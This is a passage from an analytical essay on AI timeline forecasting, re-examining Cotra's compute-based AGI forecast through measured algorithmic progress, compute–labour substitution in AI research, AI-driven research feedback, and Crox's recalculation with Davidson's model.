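*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a case in which developers invent nothing new and only train larger Transformers each year, all with the same mixture-of-experts design. Training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the recent trend among notable models. Measured against the LSTM, efficiency improves by 63% a year, so the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 17 months. Measured against an ordinary Transformer, efficiency is about 2 times higher throughout and doesn't improve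 from year to year.

Both measurements are correct and differ only in the reference, the old algorithm to which the researcher compares the new models. This partly supports Yudkowsky's suspicion about hindsight, since a forecaster who can choose the reference after the fact can find a fast trend or none.

Cotra's forecast starts from a compute requirement that assumes the algorithms of 2020, when the Transformer was already three years old. A forecaster who takes a halving time from the whole period since 2012 and applies it after 2020 therefore assumes another gain as large as the one from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer. Without the switch to the Transformer, the reconstruction to 2023 contains only about a tenfold gain, 3.7x from the new recipe and 2.6x from everything else. Estimates based on models from 2023 to 2025 avoid this problem because they mostly compare Transformers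 with each other. They still show rapid progress, and much of it may come from training data and post-training, which the experiments left out.

The gain depends on scale as much as on the reference. Chinchilla's recipe gives a gain of 3.7x at 10^22 FLOP, but the same formula gives roughly 10,000x for a run of 10^30 FLOP. The larger figure is unreliable because it is so far outside the formula's data, and a team planning to use that much compute would surely discover the flaw in the 2020 recipe first. Even so, a correction that looks minor in current models could change a requirement at the scale of Cotra's anchors by several orders of magnitude, and a halving time measured on small models would not reflect that change.

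Scale-dependent gains are also relevant to Yudkowsky's claim that progress comes in jumps. In the reconstruction, one invention accounts for 72% of the progress over eleven years. Progress still looks smooth because the invention's benefit grew gradually as developers trained larger models. A forecaster who saw only this smooth record would have no warning if the next such invention came early or late.

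### Reasoning models

The largest change in method since Cotra wrote is the reasoning model, which became prominent in 2024. Developers give a language model problems with checkable answers and use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, which makes the model more likely to repeat the kind of reasoning that led to them. The resulting model writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, and does better when it can use more compute on each question.

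Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective counts this as ordinary progress rather than the sort of upheaval that Yudkowsky seemed to predict. The invention visibly changed the trend in the length of tasks that AI models can complete. But Cotra's model doesn't track task length, and the effect was probably too small to matter in a forecast that spans a dozen orders of magnitude. Scher takes a similar approach in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, placing o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in the same performance tier as Grok 3. He says o1 might have set that tier's record for least training compute if outsiders had a good estimate of how much it used.

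The size of the gain supports this reading, at least at the faster measured rates of progress. The estimated gain from early reasoning models is tenfold, measured in compute for the main training run. If the compute needed halves every eight months, that is a little over two years of normal progress. With Cotra's average halving time of 2.4 years, it is eight years of progress at once, which would look like a break in the trend.

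The case for a change of method is that a sudden tenfold gain meets Yudkowsky's own criterion, a reduction in compute larger than a halving every two years. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he also expected the first AGI to "consume computation in a different fashion". Reasoning models do this to some extent, because they move part of the work from training to answering, and Cotra's requirement counts only training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* adds that the effects of reinforcement learning might also depend on scale, in which case the factor of ten would apply only to the models and questions in the original estimate.

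For a compute-based forecast, the important question is whether a model without this training could match a reasoning model by using more compute in its main training run. The tenfold estimate implies that it could on the kinds of questions researchers used for the comparison, but doesn't show whether it could on problems that ordinary models fail at every affordable size. On present evidence, reasoning models are better described as a large instance of ordinary progress. They are still Transformers that learn by gradient descent, and a factor of ten is far less than the ten orders of magnitude that Yudkowsky credits to the move away from simulated evolution.

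## Whether efficiency gains depend on growing compute

Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments on computers, so algorithmic progress may depend on the supply of compute. The formula for the crossing date leaves out this link because it has separate, independent growth rates for available and required compute. Yudkowsky also treats computing power and knowledge of cognition as separate factors, and says that forecasters can graph only the first. If the supply of compute does set the pace of discovery, a forecaster who expects compute to grow more slowly should also expect slower algorithmic progress. Discovery could instead speed up without any new chips if AI systems take over the research.

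### Compute as the main source of progress

In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Carl Shulman treats AI progress as the result of compute, human research on software, and the time it takes to do things one after another. Extra compute improves performance directly, but it also lets researchers run more experiments and makes them more interested in algorithms that work best on large machines. Over the history of the field, compute has grown by many orders of magnitude and research labour by only a few. Shulman concludes that forecasters should use all three inputs but put most of their modelling effort into compute, because it has changed the most.

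On this view, progress should be fast while spending on compute rises quickly, and the chance of AGI in any given year should fall later if chips stop getting cheaper and the inputs stagnate. Shulman thought Cotra's model handled this well because it describes hardware in detail and lets users enter their own views about software. He complained that Yudkowsky's dialogue blurs the claim that hardware isn't the only cause of progress, which nobody disputes, with the claim that it isn't an extremely important one.

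Vanessa Kosoy questioned whether forecasters could neglect labour just because it grows slowly. Researchers add to a stock of algorithms, so their number affects how fast the stock grows. "Labor held constant is not the same as algorithms held constant," she wrote. A group of fixed size that works for thirty years keeps adding discoveries the whole time. She also doubted that algorithms had mattered little, since the field had moved from hand-written rules to simple statistical learning and then to deep learning.

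Shulman accepted that if compute and labour had always risen together, no one could tell from history which mattered more. But he pointed to evidence that separates their effects, such as tests of old software on new computers and the results of sudden hardware changes, including the arrival of graphics chips that could do general computing. He thought this evidence suggested that hardware accounted for more of the progress in orders of magnitude, particularly if the software it made possible is counted as part of its contribution. Ho and colleagues later found that compute had contributed more than algorithms to progress in language models, without counting software that compute made possible.

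The extra credit depends partly on how improvements are attributed. When a new design makes it worthwhile to train with a thousand times more compute, the improvement can be credited to the design or to the compute. Mark Xu counted most of it as hardware progress, although he agreed that the algorithm had "unlocked" the compute. But a forecaster needs to know what would happen to algorithms if compute stopped growing. Charlie Steiner accepted that software adapts to the available hardware, but he thought software could still change AGI's hardware requirement by more than 20 orders of magnitude, and much less predictably than hardware improves.

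### A production function for research

Economists describe this kind of problem with a production function, an equation that turns inputs into output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use one for AI research. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when required compute halves. It improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour, and F combines them into research effort. The constant θ sets the overall speed. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work when many people do research in parallel.

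Kosoy's point follows from the equation, since A still rises even if K and L never grow again. But if φ is below 1, A rises by a smaller percentage each year, so the halving time gets longer. In the simplest case, with φ = 0 and λ = 1, constant effort adds the same absolute amount to A every year. If efficiency was growing at 3x a year when effort stopped growing, it would improve about 12-fold over the next ten years, compared with 59,000-fold at the old pace. In this case, a constant halving time requires effort to keep growing.

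The effect of slower compute growth depends on F, which Whitfill and Wu write as

F = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight of compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and researchers who run short of compute can choose their experiments more carefully or learn what they need from smaller ones. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and researchers increasingly have to wait for compute to test new ideas. At σ = 0, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute.

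Suppose K, L and A have all been tripling every year, compute and labour have equal weight, φ = 0 and λ = 1. Suppose also that compute for experiments now stops growing, while labour continues to triple.

| Case | Efficiency gain over the next five years | Halving time in the fifth year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps tripling | 243x | 8 months |
| Compute stops, σ = 2 (substitutes) | 77x | 9 months |
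| Compute stops, σ = 1 | 30x | 14 months |
| Compute stops, σ = 0.5 (complements) | 11x | 3 years |
| Compute and labour both stop | 6.5x | 3.7 years |

With σ = 0.5, research effort can at most double, however many researchers join, and a forecaster who extrapolated the old halving time would overstate the five-year gain 23-fold. With σ = 2, the same forecaster would overstate the gain threefold, and the halving time would soon return almost to its old value.

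A human workforce can't triple every year for long. Total staff at the leading developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to Epoch AI figures cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, but only AI labour could sustain such growth for decades.

### What four developers spent

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between compute and researchers from 2014 to 2024, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, and the size of the companies' response indicates how well one replaces the other. σ is above 1 if a company raises its research compute per employee by more than 1% when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages. The estimate was 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

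In another version, research depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest models. When those models grow tenfold, a given amount of research compute is enough for only a tenth as many such experiments. The estimate of σ was −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make experiments and labour perfect complements.

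The two versions give different results because one uses the price of a FLOP and the other uses the price of a frontier experiment. A FLOP became far cheaper, but a frontier experiment became more expensive, and its price rose faster than wages. Meanwhile, companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. If researchers need FLOP, that looks like substitution, since the companies bought more of what had become cheap. If researchers need frontier experiments, the companies were spending more on something they couldn't replace.

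The data are too weak to decide between them. Whitfill and Wu estimated research compute from one press report, which put OpenAI's 2024 research spending at a third of its training spending, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. In the second version, training compute is therefore on both sides of the equation, and the price ratio can explain only headcount. They warn that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong. Epoch AI's figures for the same company and year suggest that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

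Both versions also face general objections. If only frontier-sized experiments were useful, today's algorithms would help little with models a hundred times larger, yet developers still use the Transformer even though compute has grown by far more than that. Small experiments must therefore teach researchers something about large models. Whitfill and Wu account for this with a multiplier on the number of useful experiments, so researchers who can extrapolate reliably from runs a thousandth of the frontier size can do a thousand times as many. A constant multiplier doesn't change σ, but getting better at extrapolation would ease the compute shortage. But extrapolating from small experiments can fail. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 recipe for dividing compute between model size and text was wrong partly because they had tested it on small models.

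More than a year later, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* still called the evidence on substitution inconclusive. It proposed that companies assign random amounts of labour and compute to research teams, which would be expensive. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### Discoveries that needed large computers

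Another way to study the question is to look at individual inventions. An invention can depend on compute either because researchers need a lot of it to make the discovery or because developers need a lot of it to benefit.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, call an innovation compute-independent if its efficiency gain is similar at every compute scale, and compute-dependent if the gain grows with scale. They class the Transformer as compute-dependent, with a gain of 20x to 50x based on the translation results in its original paper. In those results, the smaller Transformer used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to match or beat a rival system that had used 7.7 × 10^19. They also class mixture of experts as compute-dependent, with a gain of about 7x.

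They tested some of these innovations with nanoGPT, a program for training small language models, at two model sizes. The compute-independent innovations together gave gains of up to 3.5x. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller model worse and left the larger one about level with the baseline. These results fit the classification, but tests on two small models can't show how the gains continue at the frontier. They conclude that hardware limits would slow progress without stopping it, because some improvements would still work on the hardware available.

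In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations used in the main training runs of Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute their inventors had used. Half of the innovations would still have been possible if no project could use more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Among the innovations that needed substantial resources, the compute used doubled every year.

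Half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments in which a few scale-dependent changes contributed far more than many small ones. But a large gain can come from an innovation that took little compute to discover. The larger model in the original Transformer paper took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP to train, thousands of times less than GPT-3. The Transformer's inventors could find it with modest resources, and most of its benefit came later, when developers trained much larger models.

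If compute growth paused, researchers might therefore benefit little from new ideas, even if they had plenty of them. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with an extreme formula in which capability equals min(A, T) · T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T² until training compute increases.

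The same appendix gives a reason to expect less stagnation than this. Researchers may have found algorithms suited to large computers because their computers were growing. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. Shulman's observation that programmers adapt software to their hardware also supports this, since they could adapt to hardware that had stopped improving. How quickly they would do so is unknown, because AI research hasn't faced such a halt since deep learning took off.

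### AI as research labour

Tom Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy includes a feedback loop that Cotra's forecast lacks. AI systems take over some of the work of AI research, which makes algorithms and chips improve faster. The resulting gain in effective compute produces more capable systems, which take over more of the work. Tasks that AI can't yet perform slow the process down.

The tasks that AI can't do limit how much it speeds up research. Suppose every research task is necessary, AI does a share f of them at no cost, and people divide their time among the rest. Research labour then becomes 1/(1−f) times as productive. Automating 1% of the tasks raises productivity by about 1%, automating half doubles it, and automating 90% raises it tenfold. The feedback is therefore weak for a long time and then strengthens quickly, provided that experiments don't become the bottleneck.

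Whitfill and Wu consider the end of this process, when an AI can fully replace a human researcher. If running one such AI takes c units of compute, research labour becomes

L = H + A · K_inf/c

H is the number of human researchers and K_inf is the compute available for running AI researchers. Labour now grows with A, since better algorithms allow more of them to run on the same chips. If compute and labour are substitutes, algorithmic progress can accelerate without limit when φ + λ is above 1. If they are complements, φ alone would have to be above 1, but then a constant number of human researchers could already have produced the same acceleration, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. The numerical case, with φ = 0 and λ = 1, is exactly on the border for substitutes, so efficiency would keep improving at a constant exponential rate with no new people or chips.

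*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates two effects of better technology. A given amount of compute supplies more AI research, and a smaller share of research tasks still needs a human. The model treats these tasks as complements, so the first effect can't replace the second. For example, if a system can't choose good research questions, people still have to choose them, however many copies of the system are running. The model deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for experiments, so it can't show whether they would prevent an acceleration.

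### How strong the feedback is now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, attempts to measure the feedback. Cunningham works at METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems. The paper defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. This happens when the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

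(return to research) × (research gain per point of capability) × (points of capability per unit of efficiency) > 1

The first factor is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. By the paper's figures, both have grown about 3x a year, so the ratio is 1. A 2.7-fold gain in effective compute adds about 6.5 points of capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined scale for benchmark results. The product of the two factors therefore exceeds 1 if each extra point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

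No study has measured that last quantity directly. In a survey by Anthropic, its engineers reported being about four times as productive with Claude. Cunningham and his co-authors spread this gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, and got about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. They think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4x to 2x, which by the same calculation would give 2 to 4% per point.

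The threshold is less certain than the comparison suggests, because it depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grows 10x a year, as Anson Ho guesses, and research effort still grows 3x, the return to research rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. The fourfold figure would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but the METR figures still wouldn't be. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again. OpenAI says the share of its research compute used for internal coding work by AI grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026.

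Feedback below the threshold can still shorten the halving time. In this model, if the product of the three quantities stays at 0.5, efficiency eventually grows twice as fast, on a logarithmic scale, as it would from the other research inputs alone. If those inputs stop growing, the gains slow down again. AI can therefore speed up algorithmic progress considerably while that progress still depends on more compute or more people.

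Other company figures also suggest that AI's contribution is rising, but they are self-reported, and none measures the fall in required compute. Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers and found that Claude's were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. More code doesn't imply proportionally more discoveries, and even well-chosen experiments require compute to run.

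METR got a less favourable result when it had AI agents try to make nanoGPT train faster, a problem human contributors had already worked on. The contributors' labour cost an estimated $2,500 per 1% of speedup, based on interviews. The agents found their first improvements for less, but made little progress after spending a few thousand dollars. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are only an early indication. They fit the idea that current agents quickly use up the easy improvements and that spending more on agents doesn't replace human researchers.

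Improving one part of training may also do little to reduce the total compute required. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of the training compute, and AI reduces the compute needed for one of them to almost zero. The total falls by almost half, and further progress on that process saves almost nothing. Some parts also have a natural limit. A program that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed by using the chip better. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts that such limits will produce growth spurts, in which required compute falls quickly for a while before the remaining bottleneck slows the decline.

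In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

### A constant halving time when compute slows

The recent halving times come from a period when training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year and research staff were increasing quickly. Unless the growth of one of these inputs changes, a forecaster can extrapolate the trend without knowing whether compute and researchers can substitute for each other.

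If most algorithmic improvements depend on scale, algorithmic gains might be proportional to compute growth, with both measured in orders of magnitude. An eight-month halving time measured while compute grew 4.1x a year would then lengthen to about 18 months if compute grew only 1.9x a year, the pace that Cotra's assumptions imply after 2025. At these rates, closing a gap of six orders of magnitude between available and required compute would take 12 years, compared with 8 years if compute growth slowed but the halving time stayed at eight months. Slower compute growth would delay the date both by reducing the supply of compute and by slowing the fall in the requirement.

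If AI labour can replace experiments, the error could be in the opposite direction, because required compute might keep halving every eight months after compute growth slows, or fall even faster. If labour and experiments are complements, a large supply of AI researchers would do much less to offset the slowdown. A forecaster can represent these possibilities by choosing compute growth and the halving time together instead of giving each an independent range.

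Algorithmic progress can also affect the supply of compute. More capable models bring in revenue that developers can spend on chips. AI company revenue has grown about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI. Investors still supply most of the money, so their expectations about future models matter more than sales. If algorithmic progress disappointed investors, spending on compute could slow too.

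Cotra's forecast runs to 2100, long after she expects growth in spending to slow, so the dependence of efficiency gains on growing compute matters more for her later dates than for the next few years. She leaves this dependence out of her forecast. Her ceilings on algorithmic improvement partly make up for the omission, although she didn't choose them for that reason.

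## The forecast recalculated with measured rates

Cotra assumed that better algorithms make training about 1.3x more efficient each year, and most later estimates put the gain at 3x or more. In 2025 John Crox put measured rates into a successor of her model. A year later, Scott Alexander used Crox's results in Astral Codex Ten to explain why her dates, centred on the 2050s, now look about twenty years too late. He mainly blames her estimate of algorithmic progress. Crox's text supports this only in part, because Crox also changed the estimate of how much compute AGI requires.

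### Davidson's model and Crox's corrections

The successor is Tom Davidson's 2023 model, in which AI systems speed up AI research before they can do all of it. Davidson put the median requirement at 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, about 30 times Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. His model still gave an earlier date, with a median of 2043 by Alexander's account, because the feedback from AI research outweighs the higher requirement. According to Open Philanthropy, going from AI that can do 20% of tasks to AI that can do all of them takes 10,000 times as much effective compute, and the model's median time for this is three years, which means growth of more than 20x a year.

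Davidson cited two estimates of algorithmic progress in image classifiers, both faster than the initial rate in his model. Efficiency doubled every 16 months in one and every 10 months in the other (1.7x or 2.3x a year), and he thought language models were probably improving faster. His model calculates algorithmic progress from the growth of research inputs, which he expected to be slow at first. With his default settings, efficiency improves by only about 1.3x a year until AI research attracts much more investment.

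Crox replaced these settings with Epoch AI's figures of 3x annual growth in algorithmic efficiency and 4x to 5x in physical compute. To get the 3x, he set research inputs to grow 2.4x a year and kept Davidson's assumption that each doubling of inputs produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency (2.4^1.25 is about 3). Because he chose the settings to produce this rate, the model's output isn't evidence for it. With these settings, effective compute grows about 12x a year, compared with 2.5x under the original ones.

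Crox also lowered the compute requirement. He estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, weighted by economic value, and that training them had taken about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute. In Davidson's model, AI that can do every task needs six orders of magnitude more compute than AI that can do 1% of them. A system at 2.5% has a little over five orders of magnitude left, so Crox put the requirement at 2 × 10^32 FLOP instead of 10^36.

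The 2.5% is Crox's judgement. He supports it with a test of research engineering, on which late-2024 models scored about as well as people given four hours, and with interviews in which researchers expected coding to drive early automation. He admits that the share is hard to estimate from data and could be as low as 0.25% or as high as 15%.

Running the model with each change separately shows how much each one matters.

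| Settings in Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Original settings in the interactive version | about 2040 |
| Measured growth rates only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

Crox's headline date of 2030 is an average over scenarios with dates from 2026 to 2035. The scenarios differ in how much research AI can already do, how much compute the remaining tasks need and how soon growth slows.

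### Alexander's explanation

Astral Codex Ten credits the 2030 date to Epoch AI's growth rates and doesn't mention the lower requirement. By Crox's figures, the growth rates alone would put the date in late 2034, and the lower requirement alone would put it even earlier.

Alexander's growth figures also differ somewhat. He says that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but it actually grew 10.7x, from 3.6x more physical compute and 3x better algorithms. (The two figures of 3.6x are a coincidence.) Crox gives 2.5x for Davidson's original settings, and Cotra's assumptions after 2025 also imply about 2.5x. A lower expected figure means that the forecasters underestimated the growth of physical compute by more, which changes how much of their error comes from algorithms.

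Alexander thinks Cotra's rate was too low mainly because she took it from progress on an easy target, AlexNet's accuracy. Researchers working on the largest models aim at harder targets, where measured progress is faster. He also says the choice among Cotra's horizon lengths hardly matters, because her highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. Keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes her forecast.

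He calls the corrected date successful because it matches "the current vibes". This is a weak test because nobody has built AGI, and current opinion about its date is partly based on the same compute and algorithm trends as the calculation.

### The error in years

If AGI was twelve orders of magnitude away in 2020, as Alexander roughly estimated, then starting from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP, it would require 10^35 FLOP. This is close to Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. The table below divides the twelve orders of magnitude by the yearly growth in effective compute to show how many years each rate would take. The calculation uses constant rates with no ceilings on algorithmic progress, and it doesn't rerun either model.

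| Rates | Growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed: compute 2.8x, algorithms 1.3x | 3.6x | 21.6 | 2042 |
| Algorithms halve required compute every 16 months | 4.7x | 18 | 2038 |
| Algorithms improve 3x a year | 8.3x | 13 | 2033 |
| Algorithms 3x and compute 3.6x | 10.7x | 11.7 | 2032 |

In this calculation, Cotra's decision to lengthen the 16-month halving time makes the forecast date about three and a half years later. Using 16 months, when the measured rate for language models is closer to 3x a year, adds another five years. Correcting physical compute then moves the date by little more than a year.

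The order of the corrections affects this comparison. If physical compute is corrected first, that correction brings the forecast forward by almost four years, and correcting algorithms brings it forward by another six. The order doesn't matter if growth rates are compared on a logarithmic scale. On Alexander's figures, algorithms account for 76% of the growth that the forecasters missed. Their share is 57% if the baseline is the 1.9x a year that Cotra expected for physical compute after 2025. Algorithmic progress was the larger error in both cases, but the error in compute growth was also large on Cotra's long-run assumptions.

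The ceilings make a much bigger difference. At 3x a year, algorithms reach Cotra's thousandfold limit for the medium-horizon anchor in a little over six years, and physical compute has to supply the other nine orders of magnitude. If physical compute grows 2.8x a year, as in the first row, the crossing takes 20.3 years. A forecaster who corrected only the halving time in 2020 would have moved the date by about one year instead of eight and a half.

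Alexander writes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. That is true only if "algorithmic progress" includes both the halving time and the ceiling, which are separate inputs in Cotra's model.

Faster growth also means that an error in the starting requirement shifts the forecast date less. Each order of magnitude takes 1.8 years at 3.6x a year and just under one year at 10.7x. The thirteen orders of magnitude between Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors take 23 years at the slower rate and fewer than 13 at the faster one. Uncertainty about the requirement, which is Yudkowsky's complaint, therefore affects the date less while compute and algorithms keep improving this quickly.

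They may not do so for long. Crox expects physical compute to keep growing at its current pace only until about 2030, because the data centres for the next generation of models would then cost hundreds of billions of dollars per company. He also lists energy as a constraint on training runs at around 10^29 FLOP, data at 10^30 and communication between chips at 10^31. If AGI requires more compute than developers can reach before growth slows, each remaining order of magnitude will take several years again.

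### Which line closes more of the gap

Algorithms close more of the gap than physical compute if they improve by a larger factor each year. At the assumed yearly factors of 1.3x for algorithms and 2.8x for physical compute, algorithms supply about 20% of the progress, measured in orders of magnitude. The next table applies three rates of algorithmic progress to the same gap. It uses two yearly growth figures for physical compute, the 3.6x in Alexander's comparison and Epoch AI's other estimate of about 5x, which is based on the compute used in training runs.

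| Algorithmic gain per year | With compute at 3.6x: years, algorithms' share | With compute at 5x: years, algorithms' share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 18 years, 17% | 15 years, 14% |
| 3x | 12 years, 46% | 10 years, 41% |
| 6x | 9 years, 58% | 8 years, 53% |

At 3x a year, algorithms supply slightly less than half of the progress, and at 6x they supply slightly more. Switching between the two compute figures doesn't change whether algorithms or compute contributes more in any row, and it moves the date by no more than three years. The uncertainty about algorithms is much larger. The published range around the 6x estimate is 1x to 50x, and with compute at 3.6x, the gap would close in 5 to 22 years across that range.

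The two figures for compute differ because Epoch AI's component trends don't multiply to its total. Crox notes that spending grows 2.6x a year and hardware performance per dollar improves 35% a year, which together give 3.5x, while the direct estimate he cites is 4.6x. Longer training runs may account for some of the difference. Cotra and Davidson left this source of growth out of their forecasts.

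Training runs can't keep getting longer. A developer who starts earlier has more time to train but is committed to older chips and algorithms. Epoch AI estimates when the growth will stop by projecting when training time will reach the longest run worth doing, given expected progress in hardware and software.

In a simple version of this calculation, the developer must finish by a fixed date and can't upgrade during the run. If technology improves at a continuous rate g, a run of length L delivers effective compute in proportion to

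L · e^(−g·L)

This is largest when L = 1/g. If hardware improves 1.35x a year and algorithms improve 3x, the best length is about nine months. If algorithms improve only 1.3x a year, it is about 21 months. Faster algorithmic progress therefore directly brings forward the date of AGI, but it also limits one of the ways developers have increased physical compute.

The catch-up rates of 16x to 60x a year would make the date much earlier. With compute growing 3.6x a year, the lower rate would cover the twelve orders of magnitude in about seven years, putting AGI in 2027, and the higher rate in about five, putting it in 2025. These rates don't belong in the calculation, because the first developer to build AGI will have no existing model to copy.

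The high rates also give absurd results when extended back to 2020. At 60x a year, efficiency would have improved almost 800 million-fold by 2025, and a developer could have trained a model as good as GPT-3 with about 10^14 FLOP, which one modern AI chip can do in under a second. Even at 16x a year, the training would take one chip only a few minutes. These rates come from particular models and scores between 2023 and 2025, and they can't have held for the whole period since Cotra's report.

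### Cotra's revision in 2022

Cotra revised her own timelines before most of these measurements existed. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 to 35%, from 15% in 2020, and moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040.

Her most important reason was that her 2020 forecast had required a more capable model than necessary. She had imagined one that could do almost everything a remote worker does, including scientific research in general. By 2022 she thought a model that could automate most AI research and engineering would be enough. If people would need ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI systems that made progress ten times faster could build it in one. A model that can automate AI research and engineering needs fewer abilities than one that can do all of science, so it probably takes less compute to train.

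She had also given weight to long horizons partly because she thought a transformative model would have to learn difficult new skills as efficiently as people do. Training a model to do this could require many examples that each take hours or longer. She now thought that AI systems without this ability could still speed up AI research by working on programming tasks similar to their training data, which made the short-horizon anchor more plausible.

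Both changes lower the starting requirement but do not change the halving time. A faster rate of algorithmic progress was therefore not one of Cotra's main reasons for moving her median by ten years.

Cotra's reasons for a later date included an improvement in algorithms. Chinchilla's recipe for dividing compute between model size and text required more data to train the brain-sized network in her forecast.

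A commenter on her update found this strange, because developers could still use the old recipe, so a better one should only reduce the compute needed for AGI. Another commenter replied that the effect depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. Chinchilla's recipe reduces the compute needed to reach a particular level of performance, but it raises the compute needed to train a network of a particular size in the most efficient proportions. Her forecast used brain size as an anchor, so the more efficient recipe moved the predicted date later.

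### One wrong parameter or a wrong method

The argument resumed in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, some of them from January 2026. Yudkowsky wrote there that his 2021 critique was "clearly correct in retrospect" and had almost no effect on Open Philanthropy. He blamed the organisation more than Cotra because it had chosen to sponsor and cite her work.

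Daniel Kokotajlo was the main counterexample in the discussion. He regards his later forecasts as building on Cotra's, although another commenter thought they obviously didn't. He recalled going through her spreadsheet, replacing each value with one he found more plausible, and getting a median of about 2030. A critic asked why he didn't admit that the intuition came first and the parameters afterwards, if the same method could produce 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo answered that, as far as he could tell, working with the model had changed his intuitions, but he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe.

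Another commenter defended the structure of Cotra's model, which divides the 2020 requirement by a factor for growing knowledge and compares the result with affordable compute. The commenter argued that Cotra had chosen bad values for both the requirement and the factor, and that the natural response was to correct them. The commenter compared the model to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying several uncertain quantities, and can give badly wrong answers even though no step in it is obviously mistaken.

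In a similar exchange under Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, one reader suspected that social pressure had largely settled Cotra's date in advance. The reader thought that if she had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep the answer respectable. Alexander replied that she had little freedom because she had only one study of algorithmic progress to use. The reader answered that her 2022 update had found several ways to shorten the forecast, and none of them was simply a faster halving time. Alexander also overlooked the much faster progress that the study had measured for translation.

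Cotra could have chosen the model's inputs to get a particular date, mostly by adjusting the starting requirement, but none of this shows that she did.

Alexander is right that the forecast's basic structure has held up better than Yudkowsky expected. Performance has continued to rise fairly predictably with effective compute, and no new method has made the calculation irrelevant. Alexander still credits Yudkowsky with expecting AGI before the 2050s. Yudkowsky had argued that if deep learning was going to take that long, researchers would probably find something better first. Alexander thinks deep learning itself is getting there sooner.

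The claim that one wrong parameter caused the failure is harder to defend. To move Davidson's date from 2040 to late 2028, Crox had to lower the requirement, the forecast's most disputed input, by almost four orders of magnitude. The revised forecast keeps Cotra's equation for combining compute and algorithms, but it replaces the biological comparison that Yudkowsky criticised with an estimate based on what current AI systems could do.

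### Forecasts from the length of tasks

Newer forecasts take this approach further by using a measure of ability that researchers can observe directly. METR times how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which an AI model succeeds with a given probability. This length is the model's time horizon. If it doubles every d days, a forecaster can calculate the time until it grows from its present value L0 to a target L*:

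T = d · log2(L*/L0)

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) uses a doubling time of 170 days. At that rate, models would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability about four years later, in 2029. Four years is 8.6 doublings, an almost 400-fold increase. If a month is 167 working hours, the implied starting horizon is about 26 minutes. In the post's forecast, automation starts to speed up AI research substantially when the horizon reaches around a month.

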